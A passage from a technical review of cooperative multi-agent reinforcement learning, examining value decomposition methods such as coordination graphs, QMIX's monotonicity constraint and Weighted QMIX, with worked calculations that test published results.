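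Before this change, independent Q-learners scored far higher than SAD agents with partners they had not trained with, 10.53 to 2.52, although they scored slightly lower in self-play. The SAD agents also used VDN's summed team value, and training agents more closely together may encourage more elaborate private conventions. But the two methods differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of value decomposition.

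Wolski and colleagues ran the most systematic test of such details. They trained 22 versions of other-play on Yokai, with eight runs each, and varied the type of network, the number of layers, the initial weights and several PPO settings. Eleven versions played too poorly to be worth testing, and the other 11 all used recurrent networks. Their agents scored 4.89 with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions. In this game, the architecture strongly affected whether agents learned to play well, but it made little difference to whether competent agents could play together.

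### When a convention is a good solution

Many of these criticisms do not apply if a team never changes. The Dec-POMDP objective doesn't require team members to work with partners they have never met, and Hu, Lerer and colleagues themselves treat that problem, zero-shot coordination, as different from centralised training with decentralised execution. A company that controls every robot in its warehouse can install the whole team at once. If all its robots pass on the left, it makes no difference that another company's robots pass on the right. For such a team, other-play would be the wrong objective in the Penalty Game, where it gives up half the reward.

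Relying less on observations can be an advantage when those observations are noisy. Tessera and colleagues added noise to memoryless agents' observations in two particle tasks, Simple Spread and Simple Reference. Performance fell more in Simple Spread, where the agents' actions depended more on their observations.

This reply justifies accepting conventions as solutions, but a high score is still not evidence of an ability that the task never required. A team that wins by replaying a memorised battle has solved that battle, but its win rate gives no reason to expect that it could infer hidden information in a new one, or that its architecture would help another team do so. Even a fixed team may need to work alongside people or replace a broken member with a newly trained one. Preparing for new partners does not always lower a team's score with its usual ones by much. In Hanabi, other-play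 lowered SAD's self-play score by only 0.04 points and raised its score with partners it had not trained with by almost 13.

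## How many agents one network component must consider together

In a one-shot game, the correct value of each joint action is its reward, so it is easy to check the values a team's networks have learned. Castellini and colleagues used such games to study how many agents' actions a single network should evaluate together, a choice every designer of a value-based system faces.

VDN and QMIX give each agent its own value function, while a joint network evaluates the whole team at once. Between these extremes, a designer can use networks that each evaluate the combined actions of two or three agents. If most interactions involve only a few agents, such networks might capture them without an output for each of the whole team's joint actions.

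### Factors and coordination graphs

A factor is a subset of agents whose joint actions one network component values. The team value is the sum over the set of factors $\mathcal{E}$:

$$\hat{Q}(\mathbf{a}) = \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}} \hat{Q}_e(\mathbf{a}_e),$$

where $\mathbf{a}_e$ contains the actions of the agents in factor $e$. A coordination graph shows the factors as a drawing, with a point for each agent and a link between agents in the same factor.

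Castellini and colleagues compared four structures:

- Single agents: each agent forms its own factor.
- Random partition: the team splits at random into groups of two or three, and each agent belongs to one group.
- Overlapping factors: there are as many random groups as agents, so an agent can belong to several.
- Complete factorisation: every possible pair, or every possible group of three, has its own network.

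The complete structure needs 15 networks to cover every pair in a team of six and 66 in a team of twelve. To cover every group of three, it needs 20 and 220.

They combined each structure with two learning rules, which extend the two losses in the first section from single agents to factors. Under the "mixture of experts" rule, each network learns to predict the whole reward from its own agents' actions, and the team value is the average of the predictions. Under the "factored Q-function" rule, the networks learn together so that the sum of their outputs predicts the reward. With single-agent factors, the first rule is independent learning and the second is VDN.

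### Six games

Every network had one hidden layer of 16 units. It trained on 100,000 joint actions drawn uniformly at random, and the researchers repeated each experiment ten times. They chose uniform sampling because they wanted to know how well the networks represent the whole value function, including the joint actions a good team would avoid. The main games, each with six agents, were:

- Dispersion Game: the agents split between two actions, and the reward is the size of the smaller group.
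- Platonia Dilemma: the team earns 6 if exactly one agent acts, and nothing otherwise.
- Climb Game: as in the first section, the team earns 6 if all agents choose the ideal action and 3 if none does.
- Penalty Game: the team earns 6 if all play A or all play C, and 3 if all play B. It earns nothing if only some play B, and −6 if the agents mix A and C without any B.
- Firefighting: each agent can reach two of seven houses, some of which are burning. A burning house yields 2 if one agent fights the fire and 3 if two do.
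- Aloha: six islands in a two-by-three grid each send a radio message or stay silent. A message that gets through earns 2, and one that collides with a neighbour's costs 1.

*Improved Representations for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Castellini, 2022) gives the complete results. The table shows those for the factored Q-function rule and for a joint network. Each cell lists the mean squared error over all joint actions, followed by the number of truly best joint actions that the networks also ranked as best.

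| Game (best joint actions / all) | Single agents | All pairs | All groups of three | Joint network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispersion (20 / 64) | 0.62; 5 | 0.09; 20 | 0.09; 20 | 0.00; 20 |
| Platonia (6 / 64) | 2.22; 5 | 1.69; 5 | 1.69; 5 | 0.00; 6 |
| Climb (1 / 729) | 0.58; 0 | 0.25; 1 | 0.17; 0 | 0.17; 0 |
| Penalty (2 / 729) | 2.18; 0 | 1.29; 0 | 0.54; 0 | 1.60; 1 |
| Firefighting (779 / 8,192) | 0.16; 700 | 0.00; 779 | 0.00; 779 | 1.29; 656 |
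| Aloha (2 / 64) | 4.78; 0 | 0.91; 2 | 0.07; 2 | 1.13; 2 |

The count for Firefighting covers every combination of actions and fires. In Platonia, the networks find five of the six best joint actions but rank a worthless joint action first, so the result is worse than it sounds.

Pairs did much better than single agents in four of the six games. Larger factors reduced the error further in some games, but did not always lead to better choices.

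### Why pairs are enough for the Dispersion Game

The Dispersion results follow from a short calculation. If $k$ agents choose the first action, the reward is the smaller of $k$ and $6-k$. Under uniform sampling, either action earns an agent 2.0625 on average, because its five teammates are equally likely to favour one action or the other. A single-agent network can therefore learn only this average. The average squared reward is 4.875, so the remaining error is the reward's variance:

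$$4.875 - 2.0625^2 = 0.621.$$

This matches the measured 0.62. Single-agent networks ranked 21 of the 64 joint actions correctly and found five of the 20 best, compared with about six for a random ranking.

The choices of two agents are more informative than the choice of one, because the team does better on average when the two choose differently. If $k$ of the six agents choose one action and the rest choose the other, $k(6-k)$ pairs differ, and the best fit using all pairs is $-0.75 + 0.375\,k(6-k)$.

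| Agents choosing the first action | Pairs that differ | Reward | Best fit from pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 6 | 0 | 0 | −0.75 |
| 1 or 5 | 5 | 1 | 1.13 |
| 2 or 4 | 8 | 2 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 9 | 3 | 2.63 |

The fit has a mean squared error of 0.094 and ranks all 64 joint actions correctly, as the trained networks did.

The same calculation predicts the results for the other structures. Each of the 15 pairs contributes equally, so covering one more pair lowers the error by 0.035. A random partition into three pairs should leave an error of 0.52. Six overlapping pairs should leave 0.41, as should two separate groups of three, which also contain six pairs. Castellini's measurements match these values to two decimals. Considering all groups of three adds nothing to considering all pairs, because the reward has no three-way effects. Swapping the two actions for every agent would reverse the sign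 of any such effect, but it leaves the reward unchanged.

These errors therefore came from how the team value was divided up, not from training. The experimental design made this likely, because the games have no state and every network received the same constant number as input. Each network only had to learn a fixed list of values, one for each joint action of its factor. In an earlier version of the study, *The Representational Capacity of Action-Value Networks for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Castellini, Oliehoek and colleagues (2019) mention that networks with two or three hidden layers did no better. Extra layers could hardly have helped with such a task. The experiments cleanly test ways of dividing up a team value, but they don't test how well networks generalise from one situation to another.

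With all pairs, the mixture of experts also ranked all 64 joint actions correctly, although its error was 0.55. It averages 15 predictions, while the other rule adds 15 contributions, so its values are too close together but in the same order. In games where single actions matter by themselves, averaging can also change the order. Each agent belongs to five of the 15 pairs, so relative to the effect of any one pair, averaging gives the agent's individual effect five times as much weight as the best fit would. In Aloha, sending a message is usually harmful when the neighbours act at random. The mixture of experts gave this harm too much weight, and even with all pairs it found neither of the two best joint actions.

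### What happens as the team grows

With twelve agents in the Dispersion Game, the all-pairs method still found each of the 924 best joint actions and ranked all 4,096 joint actions correctly. The joint network found only 210 of the best ones, about as many as a random ranking would (208). It had barely begun to learn, with an error of 19.5 compared with 22.8 for a network that always outputs 0.

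The joint network had enough data. The 100,000 samples included each joint action about 24 times, and the rewards contained no noise, so a table could have recorded them all. The network probably needed more training or a higher learning rate than the 0.00001 that Castellini and colleagues used for every method to keep the comparison even. With 20 agents, data would be scarce, because 100,000 samples can cover fewer than a tenth of the more than one million joint actions. Covering every pair of those agents would take 190 networks with four outputs each, or 760 values in total.

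Bigger factors were also harder to train. In the twelve-agent Dispersion Game, training with a factor for every group of three agents found only 774 of the 924 best joint actions on average, although these factors can fit the game as well as pairs can.

Firefighting is an ideal case for networks that each consider a pair of agents, because no more than two agents can reach any house. With nine agents and ten houses, there are 524,288 combinations of actions and fires. Networks for all pairs of agents ranked every combination correctly and found all 17,682 best ones. Single-agent networks found 14,887 of these, and the joint network found only 2,556.

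An Aloha message can collide with those of two or three neighbours, so networks that each consider a pair of agents can only approximate the reward. With twelve islands, the networks that covered every pair of agents still found both of the best joint actions. Groups of three had a lower error but found only one, and the joint network found neither. When Castellini and colleagues gave the networks the true factors, each consisting of an island and its neighbours, the error fell to zero. A designer who knows which agents affect each other can therefore save a lot of computation without losing accuracy.

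Castellini and colleagues also conclude that random overlapping factors perform excellently on both Firefighting and Aloha. Their results support this only for Firefighting, where six random groups of three found 778 of the 779 best combinations. In Aloha with six islands, random pairs found neither of the two best joint actions, and random groups of three found one on average. With nine or twelve islands, neither structure found any.

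### When exactly one agent must act

The Platonia Dilemma is easy to explain to people but defeated almost every structure. An agent that acts earns the reward only if all five teammates idle, which under uniform sampling happens once in 32 times. An agent that idles earns it if exactly one of the five acts, which happens five times in 32. The average rewards are

$$6 \cdot \tfrac{1}{32} = 0.19 \text{ for acting}, \qquad 6 \cdot \tfrac{5}{32} = 0.94 \text{ for idling}.$$

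Each single-agent network therefore prefers to idle, and when all six do so, the team earns nothing.

Pairs make this mistake worse. The table gives the exact best fit when every possible group of a given size has a network.

| Agents per factor | Value if all idle (true reward 0) | Value if exactly one acts (true reward 6) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.81 | 2.06 |
| 2 | 5.63 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 5.63 | 3.00 |
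| 4 | 2.81 | 3.94 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 5.44 |

Increasing the factor size from one agent to two lowers the total error from 2.22 to 1.69, but more than triples the worthless joint action's lead. Castellini and colleagues report that only factors of five agents reconstructed the values correctly. According to the calculation, factors of four should already rank the right joint actions first, although the estimated values are far off.

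Factors this large eliminate the original advantage. Six networks, each covering five agents, have 32 outputs each, or 192 in total, while a joint network for this game has 64.

However, factors over pairs of agents can express a function that ranks the best joint actions first. The function $-(k-1)^2$, where $k$ is the number of agents that act, is highest when exactly one agent acts, and it contains only terms for single agents and pairs. This function fits the rewards poorly, so training on uniform data doesn't find it. A sum of individual values can also make one particular agent act and the others stay idle. The failure in Platonia therefore depends on both the training data and the size of the factors, and Castellini and colleagues suggest that greedier behaviour could break the tie between the agents.

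They tried one other way of sampling, a Boltzmann policy, in the six-agent Dispersion Game. This policy chooses a joint action with estimated value $\hat{Q}(\mathbf{a})$ with probability proportional to $e^{\hat{Q}(\mathbf{a})/\tau}$. The results barely changed, and they inferred that a method that fails on uniform data is unlikely to succeed on data from a changing policy. But their temperature $\tau$ of 1 was too high to test this for single agents. If one agent begins to prefer an action, each teammate develops an opposite preference less than a fifth as strong, so the preferences fade and the team keeps choosing almost at random. The temperature would have to be below about 0.19 for a small preference to grow into a stable split.

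### Lower error can mean a worse choice

In the Climb Game, networks with a component for every pair of agents ranked the best joint action first, while networks with components for single agents or groups of three did not. Castellini and colleagues suggest that the networks using groups of three fit this joint action poorly because that let them fit the other 728 better.

The exact fits show why factor size has an erratic effect. Their estimates for the value of the ideal joint action are −1.2 with single agents, 3.2 with pairs, −0.7 with groups of three and 5.2 with groups of four. The value depends only on how many agents choose the ideal action, and the fit is a straight line in that number for single agents, a parabola for pairs and a cubic for groups of three. All these curves have to fall from 3 when no agent chooses the ideal action to about 0 when a few do. The parabola then turns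 up again, while the cubic turns down at the far end, where all agents choose the ideal action.

The success of pairs here is therefore partly luck. If the ideal joint action had a reward of zero, the best fit from pairs would still value it at 2.6 and the safe joint actions at 2.0, so the team would give up a certain reward of 3 and get nothing. The networks ranked the ideal joint action first mainly because of the shape of the curve. Its reward, which appeared in only about one sample in 729, had little effect on the ranking.

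In the Penalty Game, pairs had a lower prediction error than single agents (1.29 compared with 2.18), but the joint action they ranked first had a reward of 0. Single agents chose the safe joint action, which has a reward of 3, so choosing an architecture by prediction error alone would be a mistake in this game. None of the factored methods found either of the best joint actions, even with five agents per factor.

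The error still matters in longer tasks, where inaccurate values can lead to poor decisions at earlier steps, as they did for VDN in the two-step task above.

### Deep coordination graphs

The networks in these experiments could not be used directly for a task like StarCraft. Each pair of agents had its own network and had to try every combination of actions for itself. Castellini and colleagues also calculated the value of every joint action to find the best one, which takes too long with a large team.

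Böhmer, Kurin and Whiteson (2019), in *Deep Coordination Graphs*, solved both problems well enough to use pairs on standard benchmarks. A shared recurrent network summarises each agent's history as a vector $h_i$. One further network $f$ values single actions, and another network $g$ values pairs of actions:

$$Q(\mathbf{a}) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i f(a_i \mid h_i) + \frac{1}{2|\mathcal{E}|}\sum_{\{i,j\} \in \mathcal{E}} \big[g(a_i, a_j \mid h_i, h_j) + g(a_j, a_i \mid h_j, h_i)\big].$$

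All pairs share the same $g$, so the number of weights doesn't grow with the number of pairs, and the experience of any two agents helps train the values for every pair. Using both orders of the two agents keeps their numbering from affecting the result.

When agents have many actions, the number of network outputs needs a further reduction. Two agents with 13 actions each have 169 joint actions, each with its own output, and training updates only one of these outputs at a time. Böhmer and colleagues therefore approximate the table of pair values by a sum of $K$ products. Each product multiplies a number for the first agent's action by a number for the second's. With $K = 1$, the network has 26 outputs instead of 169.

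The agents choose a joint action by passing messages along the links. Suppose agent 2 is linked to agents 1 and 3. Agents 1 and 2 earn 3 if both play A and 2 if both play B. Agents 2 and 3 earn 1 if both play A and 4 if both play B. A pair earns nothing if its actions differ.

1. Agent 1 sends agent 2 the best value their pair can reach for each of agent 2's actions: 3 for A and 2 for B.
2. Agent 3 does the same: 1 for A and 4 for B.
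3. Agent 2 adds these up, gets 4 for A and 6 for B, and chooses B.
4. Agent 2 also sends messages in the other direction, which include what it has learned from the rest of the graph. Agent 1 learns that the team can reach 4 if it plays A and 6 if it plays B, so it chooses B too.

Message passing always finds the best joint action if the graph contains no loops. When every pair of agents is linked, the graph has many loops, and messages can keep circulating without settling. Subtracting the average from each message often helps, but it gives no guarantee. *Self-Organized Polynomial-Time Coordination Graphs* (2021) points out that finding the best joint action on an arbitrary graph is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case, and that even getting within a fixed ratio of the best value is NP-hard. Its method uses only graphs that can be solved exactly and efficiently,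 and chooses among them according to the situation.

Message passing also requires the agents to communicate before every action, so a deep coordination graph rules out the strictly decentralised execution that VDN and QMIX allow. Böhmer and colleagues argue that many applications, such as power grids and taxi fleets, permit central or distributed control.

### Do the one-shot results carry over?

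Castellini and colleagues argue that their negative results should carry over to longer tasks, because Q-learning turns each step into a one-shot choice among joint values. They are more cautious about their positive results, since success in a one-shot game does not guarantee success in a task with states and exploration.

The best evidence that the results carry over comes from a hunting task by Böhmer and colleagues, with eight agents and eight prey on a ten-by-ten grid. Two agents that catch a prey together receive a reward of 10, and an agent that tries alone receives a penalty. VDN did as well as a graph connecting every pair of agents when there was no penalty, but failed completely when the penalty was 1.5. At a penalty of 2, VDN, QMIX and independent Q-learning all had a final return of 0. The graph connecting every pair came close to the best possible return in every run. QTRAN,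 whose joint network covers all eight agents, also learned the task but needed more experience.

Agents in a coordination graph also share information about what they observe. If this alone explained their success, they should also have beaten VDN in the comparison without a penalty. They had an advantage only when failed coordination was penalized, as one would expect if the advantage comes from assigning values to pairs of actions.

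Sharing weights was essential, because learning was very slow when each pair had its own network, as in Castellini and colleagues' study. Leaving out pairs also made the results unreliable. With links arranged in a line, a ring or a star, some runs found a nearly optimal policy and others received no reward. Böhmer and colleagues suspect that in the failed runs, the first successful captures happened to involve agents with no link between them, so no pair network learned that joint captures are rewarded.

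The StarCraft results are less encouraging. Deep coordination graphs did poorly with a full table of pair values. With the simplest approximation of that table, they did about as well as VDN on nearly all of the six maps. A version that also used the global state during training matched QMIX, but adding the state to VDN brought similar gains. Böhmer and colleagues conclude that relative overgeneralisation probably isn't a problem in StarCraft battles. Pair values therefore help where we would expect from the one-shot games, but StarCraft, the field's most popular benchmark, may rarely require them.

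### Which pairs to keep

A graph with all pairs is the safe choice when nobody knows which agents affect each other, but the number of links grows with the square of the team size. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *Context-Aware Sparse Coordination Graphs*, let the system choose the links itself. For each pair, they measure how much agent $i$'s payoff varies with agent $j$'s action:

$$\zeta_{ij} = \max_{a_i} \operatorname{Var}_{a_j}\big[q_{ij}(a_i, a_j)\big].$$

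If this variance is small, agent $i$ can largely ignore agent $j$, and the system drops the link between them. The probability that dropping a link leaves both agents' choices unchanged has a proven lower bound, which rises as the variance falls.

They tested the method on longer versions of several one-shot games. In their version of Aloha, ten islands have queues of waiting messages, and the reward is -10 for a collision and 0.1 for a successful message. In their version of the Climb Game, five agents must walk to a common goal instead of naming an action. They report that their sparse graphs typically halved communication and performed significantly better than fixed graphs connecting every pair of agents.

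The hunting results, where missing links made learning unreliable, seem to contradict this, but the two studies chose links differently. Böhmer and colleagues fixed them in advance, regardless of which agents were near each other, while Wang, Zeng and colleagues updated them as the situation changed. The task's structure also matters. In the Dispersion Game, every pair contributes equally, so dropping any pair reduces accuracy, whereas in a two-by-five grid of islands, only 13 of the 45 pairs are neighbours.

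Other recent systems also use pairs. *PairVDN* (Buzzard, 2025) finds the best joint action with dynamic programming and reports better results than VDN and QMIX on Box Jump, a new task with many agents. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses all pairs on Simple Spread. Each pair's value depends only on the positions and velocities of its two agents, and the paper's error bound includes a separate term for what this leaves out.

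### Tasks that involve the whole team

No fixed factor size is enough for every task. Gupta, Hare and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Graph Policies*, prove this for pairs with a parity game, in which a team of at least three agents earns 1 if an even number of them act and 0 otherwise. Take three agents, add up the values of the joint actions in which an even number act, and subtract those in which an odd number do. Any term that depends on only one or two agents cancels out, because each of its values appears equally often with a plus and a minus. The parity rewards give 4, so no sum of such terms can equal them. (The published proof gets −2 because of a sign error, but its conclusion is correct.)

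The same argument works for larger factors. With six agents, even if there is a network for every group of five, the best they can do on uniform data is predict 0.5 for every joint action. Yet the game is trivial to play, since the team always earns 1 if nobody acts. A network may therefore need to consider many more agents to represent all the rewards than to choose well.

Gupta and colleagues also tested a harder game related to the Platonia Dilemma. Six agents each receive a private random number between 0 and 1, and the team succeeds only if the two agents with the highest numbers act and the others don't. If each agent acts whenever its number exceeds two thirds, the team succeeds 33% of the time. QMIX succeeded in 23% of games and deep coordination graphs in 45%. Gupta and colleagues' method, which uses attention to relate every available action of every agent to all the others, succeeded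 in 96%.

This result is weak evidence about factor size, because the new method also combines all six agents' observations before any agent acts. An agent that knows all six numbers can check whether its own is among the top two. Removing the connections between agents reduced success to the level of the independent methods, as one would expect if the shared information made the difference.

The 45% for deep coordination graphs is more informative, because a sum over pairs can rank the correct joint action first in every case. With $k$ active agents, the sum can use $-(k-2)^2$ to favour exactly two, and subtract a penalty for each pair in which the lower-numbered agent acts and the higher-numbered one idles. Pairs were therefore enough to represent a perfect solution, but the system did not find it, either because training led to a different function or because message passing failed to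 find the best joint action.

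## Whether training can replace the monotonicity constraint

Because of its monotonicity constraint, QMIX cannot represent the true values of many games, however it is trained. One response is to keep the constraint but change which errors the training loss penalizes most. A more radical response is to drop the constraint and rely on training to make the agents' separate choices consistent with the team value.

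### Weighted QMIX

Any deterministic joint policy is the best choice under some monotone function, so the constraint never forces a team to act badly. Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues (2020), in *Weighted QMIX*, blame QMIX's mistakes on the fit, which treats an error on a useless joint action as no less serious than an error on the best one. They add a weight $w$:

$$\min_{q \text{ monotone}} \; \sum_{\mathbf{a}} w(s,\mathbf{a})\,\big(Q(s,\mathbf{a}) - q(s,\mathbf{a})\big)^2.$$

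"Central" weighting gives the best joint action a weight of 1 and all others a smaller weight $\alpha$. "Optimistic" weighting gives a weight of 1 to every joint action whose value the monotone function underestimates, and $\alpha$ to the rest, so it doesn't require knowing the best joint action in advance.

Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the problem with the 3-by-3 game, but they misidentify the best monotone fit. Theirs values (A,A) at −12 instead of 8 and has a squared error of 400, whereas the fit from an earlier section, which values (A,A) at 8 and everything else at −6, has an error of 288. The problem does occur in a slightly different version of the game, in which (B,B) has a payoff of 3 and (C,C) a payoff of 5. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this version.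 Its best monotone fit ranks A last, with an error of 326, compared with 410 for the best fit that ranks A first. Central weighting with $\alpha = 0.5$ changes these errors to 270 and 205, so the correct ranking then has the lower error.

Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues also offer a proof that, for any joint values, some positive $\alpha$ makes the fitted function rank the best joint action first. The proof overlooks ties, as a two-action game shows:

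| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays A | 4 | 3 |
| Agent 1 plays B | −12 | 0 |

If agent 2 ranks A first, a monotone function must value (B,A) at least as highly as (B,B). The best it can do is value both at −6, with a weighted error of $72\alpha$. If agent 2 ranks B first, the function can give (A,A) and (A,B) the same value and fit the other two payoffs exactly, with an error below $\alpha$. The second fit has the lower error for every $\alpha$, so agent 2 plays B and the team earns 3 instead of 4. Tao and colleagues likewise found a game in which no $\alpha$ makes the team settle on the best joint action.

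Where the proof does apply, it requires a very small $\alpha$. With five agents, twelve actions each and a discount factor of 0.99, $\alpha$ must be below about $4 \times 10^{-10}$, even if the best joint action beats the next best by the largest possible difference in reward. The experiments used values from 0.1 to 0.75, and performance fell considerably when $\alpha$ was too low.

The practical system adds a second joint network with no monotonicity constraint. The monotone network selects the next joint action, and the unrestricted network estimates that action's value for the learning target. In the eight-agent hunting task from the previous section, with a penalty of 2 for lone attempts, both weightings succeeded and learned faster than QTRAN, while QPLEX failed. QMIX also failed, both on its own and with only the weights or only the extra network added, so the gain came from combining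 the two.

The StarCraft results were mixed. With a million steps of heavy exploration instead of the usual 50,000, both versions beat all the other methods on two easier maps. They also learned to play six Hydralisks against eight Zealots, which QMIX did not. They did badly on the map with six Zealots against 24 Zerglings until the researchers changed the design of the unrestricted network.

### The case for dropping the constraint

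*Beyond Monotonicity* (Hu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) removes the absolute-value step that keeps QMIX's mixing weights nonnegative. Without that step, the agents can still choose badly even when the network fits every payoff.

Take the 3-by-3 game with 12 in place of 8, and leave out action C. Suppose each agent values A at 0 and B at 1, and the mixing network combines the values $x$ and $y$ of the two chosen actions as

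$$Q^{tot} = 12 - 24x - 24y + 36xy.$$

This correctly gives 12 for (A,A), −12 when only one agent plays A, and 0 for (B,B). But both agents prefer B, so they play (B,B) and earn 0 instead of 12.

Hu, Cui and colleagues argue that nearly greedy exploration drives training away from such solutions. Their analysis covers one-shot games with a single best joint action. Each agent chooses actions with probability proportional to $e^{Q_i(a_i)/\tau}$, where a low temperature $\tau$ makes it nearly greedy. If $\mu_\tau(\mathbf{a})$ is the resulting probability of joint action $\mathbf{a}$, and $y(\mathbf{a})$ its true reward, the loss is

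$$L_\tau = \sum_{\mathbf{a}} \mu_\tau(\mathbf{a})\,\big(y(\mathbf{a}) - Q^{tot}(\mathbf{a})\big)^2.$$

They model training as a continuous descent along the gradient of this loss, and state three theorems about solutions that fit every payoff exactly:

- With uniformly random data, there are infinitely many such solutions, and some violate IGM.
- With nearly greedy data, the solutions that satisfy IGM are stable.
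- With nearly greedy data, the solutions that violate IGM are unstable saddle points, which training leaves after a small disturbance.

They tested the idea on two one-shot games with $\varepsilon$-greedy exploration. In the full 3-by-3 game, with a payoff of 12 in place of 8, the free network learned all nine payoffs, and both agents ranked A first. QMIX estimated the payoff of (A,A) as −12, and its agents settled into the self-sustaining avoidance of A described earlier.

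This game is less biased against A than the original, because with a payoff of 12 all three actions average −4 against a random partner. The second game is harder. The team earns 12 if both agents play A, 10 if either plays C, and 0 otherwise, so C always earns 10 while A averages 7.3 against a random partner. The free network again learned every payoff and chose (A,A), while QMIX chose (C,C).

However, QTRAN also learned both games exactly. QPLEX chose (A,A) in both, although its values for other joint actions were far off, such as −790 for one worth 10. A team therefore did not need an unconstrained mixing network to find the best joint action in these games.

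A designer who controls the reward can also change it. In 2021, Hu, Harding and colleagues replaced the payoff of −12 in the first game with −0.5, and QMIX then ranked (A,A) first. The change leaves the best joint action the same but makes the penalty for a failed attempt much smaller, so A is the better choice if the partner plays it more than about 4% of the time, compared with 33% before.

### Why the instability proof fails

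The loss $L_\tau$ is a weighted sum of squares, so it is never negative. It is zero at any solution that fits every payoff, regardless of how the agents rank their actions. All such solutions are therefore global minima. None of them is a saddle point, because the loss cannot decrease in any direction from a global minimum.

A direct calculation gives the same answer. Differentiating each term of the loss twice produces several pieces, and all but one contain the error $y - Q^{tot}$, which is zero here. For a small change in the agents' values in direction $\mathbf{v}$, the curvature of the loss is

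$$2\sum_{\mathbf{a}} \mu_\tau(\mathbf{a})\,\big(\nabla Q^{tot}(\mathbf{a}) \cdot \mathbf{v}\big)^2 \;\geq\; 0.$$

The instability was supposed to come from the way the policy changes with the values, but that dependence drops out of this formula. In the two-action example, when agent 1's value for A is raised and its value for B is lowered by the same amount, the theorem predicts a curvature of about −240 at a temperature of 0.1, but the true curvature is about +288. Hu, Cui and colleagues' proof that consistent solutions are stable also ends in a square, and that calculation does not depend on the solution being consistent.

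Their proof also wrongly assumes that if the team's current joint action is not the best one, some agent can raise the reward by switching to its part of the best joint action. In their game, if one agent switches from B to A at (B,B), the reward falls from 0 to −12. Both agents have to switch together, which is why the game is hard.

The gradient in the theorems also includes the effect of the agents' values on how often each joint action occurs, whereas the Q-learning used in the experiments treats the recorded data as fixed. The argument still fails despite this difference, because both kinds of update are zero once the learned values match every payoff.

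This does not cast doubt on the experimental results, but they need another explanation. Training does not move away from an exact fit that is inconsistent, so whatever leads the free network to the right ranking probably acts earlier, while the fit is still poor. The initial weights and the order in which the agents discover the payoffs may both matter.

### What the larger experiments changed

The full method of Hu, Cui and colleagues does more than remove the constraint. Without it, the agents' separate best actions may no longer give the highest next team value, which the ordinary learning target needs. The new method therefore uses the next joint action that the team actually took:

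$$y = r + \gamma\, Q^{tot}(s', \mathbf{a}'),$$

and averages such targets over different numbers of steps. It also pays the team a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. One network learns to predict the output of another, fixed random network, and the bonus is its prediction error, which is large in states the team has rarely visited.

With these changes, the free network beat QMIX, QPLEX and QTRAN on three StarCraft maps and in three football scenarios, with five training runs for each. In football, it learned slowly at first and then improved sharply. Hu, Cui and colleagues attribute this to escaping unstable saddle points, but that explanation depends on the theorem and fails with it. The free network had no advantage on two other StarCraft maps. On the map with five Marines against six, it learned more slowly than QMIX before reaching a similar level, and on the map with ten mixed units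 against twelve, it was slightly slower.

Their ablation shows that removing the constraint is not enough. Without the other changes, the free network did very poorly on the map with eight mixed units against nine, and they conclude that the constraint is "indeed beneficial in most cases". They also tried the new target and the bonus on ordinary QMIX. Neither helped consistently, and the bonus tended to slow learning. But they don't report results for the free network with only the new target or only the bonus, so it's unclear whether it needs both.

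Hu, Harding and colleagues isolated the constraint more cleanly by using two actor-critic methods whose critics contain a mixing network. Each agent's policy chooses its actions in these methods, so the team doesn't need a monotone critic to act consistently. Removing only the absolute-value step made both methods learn less efficiently on StarCraft and hurt one of them in a hunting task. They suggest that the constraint reduces the search through useless functions during training. In StarCraft, most of the reward comes from damage to enemies, which adds up across agents, so a monotone function is a sensible starting point.

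They also tuned several value-based methods in the same way and averaged each method's scores over the harder StarCraft maps and a hunting task. QMIX scored 94.9%, QPLEX 92.5%, VDN 91.2% and Weighted QMIX 90.5%. With the map-by-map tuning described earlier, QMIX won at least 93% of battles on all three maps where the free network later did better. The weaker QMIX results in the 2025 comparison may therefore be due as much to its settings as to monotonicity.

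Some recent designers keep the constraint for its guarantee. *Agent Q-Mix* (2026), which trains teams of language models, still uses non-negative mixing weights so that each model can choose its action separately. *Learning Who Talks to Whom* (2026), which schedules communication between language models, calls the resulting limits "the price of monotonicity" and claims only that a monotone function suffices for its set of communication actions.

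### Suboptimal stable points

Tao and colleagues give a better account of how training gets stuck. The team's current best joint action affects the loss because it determines which data the team collects and, in some methods, how much weight each error gets. To test a joint action, the researchers fix the data and weights as if it were the team's current choice, then minimise the loss. The joint action is a stable point if the agents' best actions after the fit reproduce it. It is strongly stable if this happens for every best fit, and weakly stable if it happens for only some. This extends the earlier analysis of self-sustaining habits to more kinds of mixing network.

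The hunting task shows how exploration determines which points are stable. Two predators have six actions each, one of which is "capture". A joint capture earns 10, a lone attempt incurs a penalty, and anything else earns nothing. If each predator acts at random with probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise does not attempt a capture, it attempts one with probability $\varepsilon/6$.

A monotone function can rank "capture" last and undervalue the rare joint captures, or rank it first and overvalue the more common lone attempts. With a penalty of 2, the exact best fit ranks "capture" last if fewer than about 29% of actions are random. With a penalty of 5, the threshold is about 91%. QMIX usually takes 5% of actions at random, which is far below both thresholds, so avoiding the prey is stable at either penalty.

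Tao and colleagues' experiments with eight predators fit this pattern. At a penalty of 2, QMIX learned to hunt if exploration declined over a million steps instead of 50,000, or if all actions stayed random during training. At a penalty of 5, it failed either way. When all actions are random, the exact fit narrowly favours "capture" at this penalty, but the average rewards don't. Capturing earns a higher average reward only if the partner tries it more than 25% of the time, and a random partner tries it 17% of the time. At a penalty of 2, the threshold is 14%.

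Training can get stuck with more expressive networks too. Tao and colleagues found games, including one that QMIX solves easily, in which QPLEX has several bad stable points. This is consistent with the convergence theorem for IGM functions, which assumes that every round finds the exact best fit. At the bad points, gradient descent on QPLEX's weights stops before reaching that fit.

By the same definition, a free mixing network makes every joint action weakly stable and none strongly stable. It can fit all the payoffs exactly whichever joint action the agents' own values rank highest, so minimising the loss does not favour one ranking over another.

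### Removing bad choices in rounds

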